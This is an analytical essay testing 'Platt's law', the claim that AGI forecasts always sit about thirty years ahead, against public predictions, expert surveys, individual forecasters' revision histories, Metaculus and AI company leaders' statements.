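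The cut solves one problem but creates another, because it removes only long forecasts. Removing the most distant tenth of a list makes the old 45th percentile the new median, which can only lower the median or leave it unchanged. Part of the fall from 30 years to 25 is therefore an effect of the cut. Because the cutoff is a fixed calendar year, someone who wrote in 1960 could look 140 years ahead and stay in the sample, while someone who wrote in 2010 could look only 90 years ahead. The longest forecast allowed shrinks by a year every year, which holds down the slope of the fitted line. The improved fit is weak evidence for the moving-date version, since the cut would have flattened a line that was too steep whether or not the law was true.

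A median needs no such cut, because a forecast of 2207 affects it no more than one of 2107. The uncut median of thirty years is therefore the best single figure for the average version of the law, but it changes with the choice of years. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the essay, thought the data were only "semi-decent" from 1994 onwards, and from then on he saw a median of about 35 years. He added that the changing mix of people in the sample might have kept this median steady.

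### Does the date move?

The moving-date version of the law implies that the forecast distance stays the same over time, so it should not correlate with the year of the forecast. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, which is close to zero and, with about sixty predictions, could easily be chance. It also compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones. For any given number of years, the shares of the two groups that expected AI within that many years differ by at most about 15 percentage points.

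The correlation of 0.13 supports the law less than it seems to. In a regression, the slope of distance against time equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the distances and divided by the spread of the forecast years. If, for illustration, the distances had a standard deviation of sixty years and the forecast years one of fifteen, a correlation of 0.13 would mean that the distance grows by about half a year each year, so the predicted date recedes by about eighteen months every twelve months. When a few people name dates centuries away, a correlation near zero is consistent with a predicted date that recedes by one year per year or by much more. AI Impacts itself warned that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so their similarity is unsurprising.

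Only the oldest predictions stand out. All six from before 1980 in the cleaned list are less than thirty years ahead. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, this would happen 1.6% of the time. This suggests that the early forecasters were more optimistic than later ones, in which case the distance has grown. But six is a small sample, and Turing's prediction of fifty years and Good's of thirty-five would both have been exceptions if the list had recorded them at those distances.

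Scott Alexander reviewed the same evidence for the law's weaker versions in *Biological Anchors*. He thought it "truish" that the typical predicted date moves later by about a year per year if one compares 1960 with the present, but not obviously true after 1980. He gave much the same answer on whether forecasts average thirty years ahead, though he didn't think such an average would discredit them, since any set of forecasts has some average. The average here was 25 years after Barnett removed the late dates, and Cotra's forecast was 32 years ahead. Alexander left open whether the seven-year difference was enough to show that her forecast didn't simply follow the pattern.

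The recorded predictions support the average version of the law, with a median somewhere between 25 and 35 years ahead. But individual forecasts range from a few years to two centuries, so little follows from that median, and Alexander is right that an average alone doesn't show that any forecaster did something wrong. The predictions also support the loose version, that forecasts tend to fall a few decades ahead, although more than a fifth of forecasters expected to wait over 75 years. The evidence for the moving-date version is weaker. People in the 1960s named dates before 2000, and people after 2000 mostly named dates well into this century, so the date has clearly moved, but the data are too sparse to show that it has moved back a year for every year that passed.

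### Who gets into the record

All of these results come from one collection of public statements, and such collections favor early dates. People who think AI is close have a reason to announce it, and journalists have a reason to print it, while people who think it is centuries away usually have nothing to announce. Surveys also reach people who would not have volunteered a date. When AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were about a decade later.

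Graphs of predicted dates leave out people who think AI is impossible, such as a philosopher mentioned by Armstrong and Sotala who argued this in 1987. Of the 257 predictions in the original search, 162 gave no timeline. Many of these were about other matters, such as what AI would do once it existed, but some were arguments that it could never exist. If the sceptics had named dates, the median prediction would probably be well over thirty years ahead.

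Other distortions make some forecasts look more distant than they were. AI Impacts, for example, records the latest year a statement allows. Nobody knows how much this offsets the missing sceptics, so the match between the median and Platt's number could be partly luck.

The collection also covers little of recent years. Wang and Potter finished their search by 2012, and AI Impacts last revised its page in December 2020. Forecasts like Hassabis's in 2026, that AGI is only a few years away, came too late to be included. If such forecasts had become typical by then, the predicted distance had shrunk to far less than thirty years, and the moving-date version of the law no longer held.

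## Do surveys of AI researchers show the same distance?

Surveys are a better test of Platt's law than quotations because the organisers decide whom to ask. They can invite researchers who expect AGI in two centuries, or who never think about it, along with those who write books about it. Respondents also answer a fixed question, so nobody has to work out whether "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

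Surveys can include people who think that AI will never match humans, a group missing from graphs of public predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys that the team ran in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, they entered every answer of "never" as 100 million years. Any other huge number would have given the same result, but leaving these people out would have made the combined date earlier.

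### Who answers

The main weakness of surveys is that most people invited don't respond. In 2022, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. In October 2023 they widened the list to six conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 responses (15%). These response rates are normal for surveys of this size.

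A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. To check, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the responders, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher. However, most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link with the dates people gave.

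Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. That makes the sample more representative than a list of famous predictions, but few of the dates rest on long reflection.

Surveys are also hard to compare with each other because each one mostly reaches new people and the definition of the event often changes. The median date can therefore move even if nobody has changed their mind.

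### The distances since 2012

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future of the field since at least 2009. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the typical expert surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts used the same name for a very demanding event, in which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The question was about feasibility, not adoption. A separate team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (20%) took part.

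*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the last survey in the table, the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. For this wave, conducted in April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercial system that could beat a highly skilled professional (at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

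| Survey | Event | Median date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | All tasks | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | All tasks | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | All tasks | 2047 | 24 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
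| Expert panel, 2026 | AGI, without that condition | about 2057 | about 31 |

The panel has two rows because the institute asked its question in two parts. Panellists first gave the chance of AGI before 2100, and then the year they would expect it if it did arrive by then. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Together these imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so 2050 is not a median date in the sense used for the other surveys.

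We can estimate the missing figure. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance on the second part has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' answers put the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so the 62.5% point, halfway between them, falls in 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough, since it combines the medians of separate answers and assumes a straight line between two points. It lies about 31 years ahead, and reporting the same answers as "AGI by 2050" makes the distance look seven years shorter.

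These surveys fit the average version of the law fairly well. If we use the midpoint of Müller and Bostrom's range, the median of the six distances is about 35 years, whichever figure we use for 2026. Charlie Steiner found the same median in the public predictions made since 1994. But the individual distances range from 24 to 45 years.

A survey could have a median near thirty years even if few respondents favoured that number. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. They fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, averaged all the curves and took the year when the average reached 50% as the median. If half the respondents were certain of success within twenty years and the rest were certain it would take over a century, the average would stay at 50% for eighty years. Any year in that gap would count as the median,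 though no respondent expected success then.

### Did the date move?

The surveys fit the moving-date version much less well. The date for all tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, when a constant distance would have put it at 2067. In the 2023 survey, fourteen months later, it was 2047. The distance therefore shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24.

The longer mailing list did not cause the drop in 2023. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two conferences covered by the 2022 survey, and their opinions closely matched those of the full sample. Grace and colleagues also found the change statistically significant among people who had answered the question in the same form. They note that ChatGPT launched between the two surveys.

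A least-squares line through the four surveys from 2016 to 2023 has a slope of about −1.4, meaning the predicted date moved about seventeen months earlier each year. Almost all of that movement comes from the last survey, and without it the slope is about −0.2. If we add Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2026 panel, the slope is about 0 if we use 2050 as the panel's date and about 0.4 if we use 2057. We can't estimate the slope precisely from six surveys with different definitions, but none of these estimates is near 1, the slope implied by the moving-date version.

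All the medians in the table fall between 2040 and 2061, although the surveys span fourteen years. For most of that time, researchers as a group seem to have expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, so the predicted wait shrank as the years passed. The method in Yudkowsky's dialogue that gives 2050 no matter what year someone uses it would have produced roughly the same pattern.

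Other forecasts from the same surveys did shift to later dates before 2022. Besides asking about all tasks, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over all occupations.

| AI Impacts survey | All occupations: median date | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2116 | 93 |

From 2016 to 2022 this date moved 28 years later, almost five years for every year that passed. It then moved 48 years earlier in a little over one year. The distances from survey to forecast date are far too long to fit even the loose version of the law.

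Forecasts for narrower milestones also moved later. The 2016 survey had asked about 18 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and when Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2022, the dates for 15 of them had moved later. Part of this shift may come from the question format. Respondents answer with a number of years from now, so they cannot name a date that has already passed, and a task that people in 2016 expected by 2021 has to move later if it is still on the list in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, but the average change was just one year. Forecasts moved far more for distant, general achievements than for the concrete steps towards them.

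Before 2022, the date for all tasks hardly moved, while the dates for occupations and most single tasks moved later. Since 2022, dates have more clearly moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years.

The 2026 panel's date of 2050 is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The difference does not show that anyone moved their forecast for AGI later, because different people were answering a different question, one that depended on what other panellists would come to accept.

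### The same people, asked twice

To find out whether researchers had changed their minds, Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. Across all respondents to the 2019 survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had not changed significantly since 2016. (They put the 2016 figure at 2058, three years earlier than Grace and colleagues do, presumably because they combined the answers differently.) But among the people who answered both times, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

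These researchers postponed their date by fourteen years in the space of three, so its distance grew from 46 years to 57. Under Platt's law, the date would have moved only three years, to 2065. This is the best evidence in the surveys that individual researchers postpone the date, and the overall medians would not have shown it. It is also evidence against a favourite distance of thirty years, because these researchers started well above thirty and moved further from it.

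The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a more recent comparison, though of forecasts about the size of AI's effects rather than the date of AGI. In mid-2025, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. About nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) answered again. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

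Because the year 2040 was fixed, a higher rating means people expected more from AI in less time. The change was modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but it was in the opposite direction from the change among the researchers from 2016 to 2019.

### How the question changes the date

Changes in opinion are hard to measure partly because small changes in wording move the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked every question about timing in two ways and randomly chose which version each person saw. Half gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half gave the probability that the event would be feasible by each of a fixed set of years, which is called the fixed-years framing.

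In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks put it 17 years ahead, in 2040. Those asked for the probability by fixed years gave answers that implied 2057, 34 years ahead. The groups were random halves of the same sample, so differing beliefs about AI cannot explain a gap this large. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

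The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, and harder to defend. The 2023 respondents put the date for all occupations 69 years after the date for all tasks, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not take over. The date for all occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for all tasks, or earlier.

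Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after people were asked to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

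The 2023 survey also provided another way to estimate a date. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years.

| How the 2023 survey reached its date | Distance |
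|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents name the years | 17 |
| Progress so far in respondents' own areas, continued at the same speed | 19 |
| All tasks, both framings combined | 24 |
| All tasks, respondents name the probabilities | 34 |
| All occupations, both framings combined | 93 |

The same survey of one profession in one month can therefore support or refute Platt's law, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues would have appeared to confirm the law if they had used only fixed years, which gave 34 years, and to refute it if they had used only fixed probabilities, which gave 17. A survey about occupations would have made the law seem absurd. The choice of probability matters too, because respondents who put the chance that AI could do all tasks at 50% by 2047 also put it at 10% by 2027, only four years ahead.

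The drop between 2022 and 2023 is too large for these effects to explain. Even the framing that produced later dates gave a shorter distance in 2023 than the two framings combined gave in 2022. A change between surveys that use the same questions is therefore better evidence than the distance in any single survey, which depends heavily on the organisers' choices.

The 2026 panellists were asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI existed, not when it would exist. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks that colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. Questions like this are easy to misread. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, readers discussed an error involving a similar question about the panel's future judgement, and the institute revised its report.

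### Who gives the shorter dates?

Respondents' dates also vary with where they studied. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to manage all tasks eleven years sooner than everyone else did. Graduates of Asian universities also gave earlier dates than North American graduates in 2016 and 2022. People in Asia were slightly less likely to respond, but correcting for this would make the overall date only about a year earlier.

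People who work on the risks of advanced AI give much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave their median dates for an AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The middle answer was 2033, seven years ahead, and the latest was 2045, 19 years ahead, compared with Platt's thirty. Such a group is bound to favor early dates, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of studying its dangers.

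Superforecasters used to expect AGI later than experts did, but now expect it earlier. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2050, judged by whether Bostrom agreed that it had. The experts, at most fifteen of them, gave about 45%. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', and both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The two questions differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change.

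*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts have no track record on AGI itself, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. Their recent forecasts of nearer events, which can be checked, have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

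A small example of this occurred while the 2026 panel was still answering. One question was about the longest software tasks an AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

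## Do forecasters who return to the question keep moving the date?

Most people in the record made only one forecast. The predicted dates can therefore get later as new people make forecasts, even if nobody postpones their own. But the usual complaint is that the same forecasters keep promising AGI and putting it off, and only repeated forecasts by one person can show that.

A revision rate measures how fast someone's date moves. If a forecaster names the year *D*₁ in year *t*₁ and the year *D*₂ in year *t*₂, the rate is

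*r* = (*D*₂ − *D*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

The rate at which a forecaster moves the date is the change in the forecast date divided by the years between forecasts. It is 0 if the date stays the same, 1 if the date moves a year later every year, and negative if the date moves earlier. Cotra's median was 2052 in 2020 and, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, 2040 by 2022. Her rate was (2040 − 2052) / (2022 − 2020) = −6, and her forecast distance fell from 32 years to 18. Researchers who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, at a rate of nearly 5.

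Suppose a forecaster thinks that a fixed amount of work remains before AGI. Each year the field does *p* times the work the forecaster expected, and the forecaster assumes that the expected pace will then resume. The forecast date slips at a rate of 1 − *p* years per year. If the field works at 65% of the expected pace, the rate is 0.35. A rate of 1 means that a year brought AGI no closer, and a rate of −6 would require the field to do seven years' work every year. Cotra is unlikely to have thought that the field had done fourteen years' work in two, so she had probably changed her mind about how much work was needed or how fast the rest would go.

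### Forecasters who held their dates

Kurzweil has kept the same date for longer than anyone else in this group. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. He repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, so his revision rate over those 25 years is 0. In 1999 his forecast would have seemed to fit Platt's law because the date was thirty years away, but that date is now three years away.

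Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has moved almost as little. In 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In November 2026 he provisionally gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can, would arrive before 2028. That places his median in 2027, so his rate over fifteen years is about −0.1.

In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes his 2021 forecast, which gave it more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The early end of his range therefore stayed at 2036, although both 10% figures are lower bounds, so his probability for that date may have changed somewhat.

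Yudkowsky certainly postponed his date, since 2020 passed without the self-improving AI he had predicted in 1999. In December 2021 he said only that 2050 seemed too late. His rate would be about 0.1 if his new date was soon after that essay, and nearly 1.4 if it was just before 2050. His date moved back one year for each year that passed only if he now expected AI in 2042, which seems late for someone who thought the signs of its approach were already plain.

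These people are not a representative sample. Kurzweil and Legg are well known partly because they kept dates that still look possible. Someone who predicted AGI by 2010 and then stopped talking about it would leave no second forecast to compare. Moravec is one of the few early forecasters with a long record of revisions, and his dates moved later as the funding he had assumed failed to appear.

### Forecasters who moved both ways

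The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published unusually full forecast histories for two of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the chance Kokotajlo gave of human-level AI by 2040. Kokotajlo put it at 30% in 2018, which Lifland reads as a median of about 2070, and at 40% in early 2020, which Lifland reads as about 2050.

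| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

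From early 2020 to December 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about eight years per calendar year. Lifland's moved earlier at about the same rate from 2021 to April 2025. Kokotajlo's then moved later by about three and a half years during 2025, and Lifland's moved later by about as much in the nine months after April. For most of a year, both dates moved later several times faster than time passed.

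Several newspapers reported this reversal, and some exaggerated it by comparing 2027, which had been the authors' single most likely year, with the authors' new medians. But when *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecast with a long tail of later dates has a median later than its most likely year, so comparing an old most likely year with a new median overstates the delay.

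In 2026 both men changed direction again. They were now giving dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Since the start of the year, both had moved at a rate of about −3, or three years earlier for each year that passed.

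The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%. He had also given even odds that before 2029 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, which they call the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". All the authors now thought this would probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

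### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, combines many people's predictions into one. It has two easily confused questions about AGI. The easier one asks when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI. The Decoder lists some of the requirements. A single system has to solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture and without special training. It also has to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and be able to explain how it works.

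The harder question is about general AI and has a longer test. The system must hold up for two hours against judges trying to expose it as a machine, do well on programming problems and exam questions from many subjects, and be able to control a robot that assembles a model car from written instructions.

| Metaculus question | When the crowd gave the forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Early 2020 | 2050 |
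| Weakly general AI | About 2022 | October 2042 |
| Weakly general AI | About 2023 | January 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | By July 2026 | September 2027 |
| General AI | By April 2026 | August 2032 |

The last two dates come from copies of the site's question lists, one on Metaculus itself and one stored by Longterm Wiki.

In early 2020 the crowd's date for weakly general AI was thirty years away, as in Platt's law. It then moved about seven years closer in two years and almost seventeen years closer in the year after that. Since about 2023 it has moved later by roughly half a year per year, and January 2026 passed without anyone meeting the criteria. That delay may be weak evidence about what AI can do, because the question requires one system to meet all the criteria, and part of the forecast is about when somebody will bother to build and test one.

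A crowd's forecast can also change because its members change. About 1,800 people had forecast the harder question by spring 2026, and many of them probably joined after ChatGPT made the subject popular. The Metaculus forecast is therefore weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecast histories are, though its date moved earlier over the same years as theirs.

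### Did the dates follow progress?

Forecasters may move their dates in response to evidence or to fashion. One way to tell is to check whether progress was faster than they expected while their dates were getting closer. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that it was. His own forecasts were among those that had underestimated progress.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
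| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
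| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. They expected AI to take about thirty years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward, but it took less than two. Todd had been no bolder, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also points out that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

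Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When ability grows steadily, a score takes about as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

His scoring supports the direction in which forecasters moved their dates, but it does not show that they moved them by the right amount. Nearly all of the forecasts he scored are about tests, revenue and single achievements. AI can beat expectations on all of these and still lack something that AGI needs, and then a much earlier date for AGI would be a mistake.

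Progress relative to expectations also explains why some dates moved later in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. That was faster than before, but he had seen good arguments that AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks half the time by then, and it could not. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and gave the end of 2029 as his own median. By April 2026 new models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four.

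Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also checked their scenario against reality. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of its pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A forecaster who had expected the scenario's pace had good reason to postpone the date after the February estimate and to reverse part of that delay after the later ones.

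But measurements don't account for every revision. In mid-2024 Lifland moved his date from 2038 to 2035, partly, he said, because he had spent a lot of time around people with earlier dates. Kokotajlo had estimated that an automated coder would need to manage tasks three years long. In April 2026 he cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He may be right about the model, but he based the new number on judgement rather than a test.

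Forecasters also disagreed about how much METR's November estimate should change anyone's forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, argued that people were mostly catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before. He still gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under a 50% chance. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued that forecasters were overreacting. He pointed out that METR had studied how fast AI research was becoming automated, not the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches top experts at everything. People with late dates usually doubt that next step, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. He also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably caused some of the speed-up.

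Tadepalli's first objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it limits what the November revisions can show about AGI.

Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that an AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their forecast depends on the step METR did not study.

### Is AGI always a few years away for company leaders?

More recently, some have suspected that the heads of AI companies keep predicting AGI the same few years ahead. These leaders have investors to attract, and "two or three years" sounds exciting but isn't easy to check. Critics compare this with Elon Musk's promises of fully self-driving cars, which almost every year from 2015 he expected within about a year. If the suspicion is correct, these leaders have a revision rate near 1, as in the moving-date version of the law, but at a much shorter distance than thirty years.

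Musk's statements about AI fit the pattern fairly well. In March 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. His forecast moved back by about 0.5 years for each year that passed if we use the earlier of his new dates, and by about 1.1 if we use the later.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a less clear case. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years an AI could seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. In February 2025 he expected something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Over that year and a half, the middle of his range moved about a year later, a rate of 0.6 years per year. But doing original research is much harder than holding a conversation,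 so he may not have postponed his forecast. Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a date specific enough that any delay would be noticed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this prediction into a testable claim and gave it a chance of about 6%.

Hassabis fits the suspicion least. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and in March he spoke of five to ten. In the second half of 2026, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*, he expected it within two to three years. The midpoints of these ranges give him a rate just above 0 from the January statement and below −2 from the March one. Neither rate is very reliable, since statements made only two months apart give such different results, but both are well below 1.

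By September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the four were leaders' predictions about 2025, from Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Todd found that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. The two results are compatible, because a ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd's evidence suggests that most of the leaders are usually a little late, rather than making predictions that never come true.

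### What this does to the law

Around 2020, several of these forecasters were close to Platt's thirty years. Kokotajlo and the Metaculus crowd expected human-level AI in thirty years, and Cotra expected it in 32. In 2021, Karnofsky and Lifland both expected it in 39. Yudkowsky had good reason to notice a pattern when he wrote his essay, although these forecasts were not independent. Lifland, for instance, recalled that his dates had been roughly the same as Karnofsky's.

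By 2026, the forecasters who had returned to the question mostly gave dates less than ten years away, so neither the average version nor the loose version of Platt's law still holds for them. Whether it held before depends on when they were asked. Kokotajlo's forecast date was about 52 years away in 2018, thirty in early 2020 and ten by that November, so an average of the three is not a useful summary of his forecasts.

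The moving-date version of Platt's law fits the evidence worst. Kurzweil and Legg held their dates, Cotra brought hers forward, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs in both directions. Musk came closest to steadily postponing his date by a year for each year that passed, but over less than two years. But most of these histories begin after 2017, when AI was improving quickly, so forecasters in the 1970s and 1980s may still have kept postponing their dates, as Moravec did.

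Changing definitions make all of these rates less certain. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave 2030 for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome, and in November 2023 he gave 2027 for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The AI Futures Project plots both on one line as forecasts of AGI. In August 2026 his medians for an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher were about a year apart, so he could seem to postpone AGI by a year by switching from one to the other. Anyone who confused the two Metaculus questions would see a five-year jump.

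Some forecasts don't define AGI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. The report grades its own predictions every year, and it marked two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition of AGI, its authors could declare success in 2027 or name a later year, and nobody could show that they had moved the date.

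## Can a date that keeps receding be a rational forecast?

In one simple model, someone who says "thirty years" in 1990, in 2000 and again in 2010 is right every time, even though they seem to have learned nothing in between.

Suppose AGI needs a discovery that could come at any moment, and the chance of somebody making it in the next year stays the same until somebody does. If that chance, called the hazard rate, is *h*, the probability of another *s* years without AGI is e^(−*hs*). This falls to one half when *s* = ln 2 / *h*, so a median of thirty years means *h* = ln 2 / 30, or about 2.3% a year.

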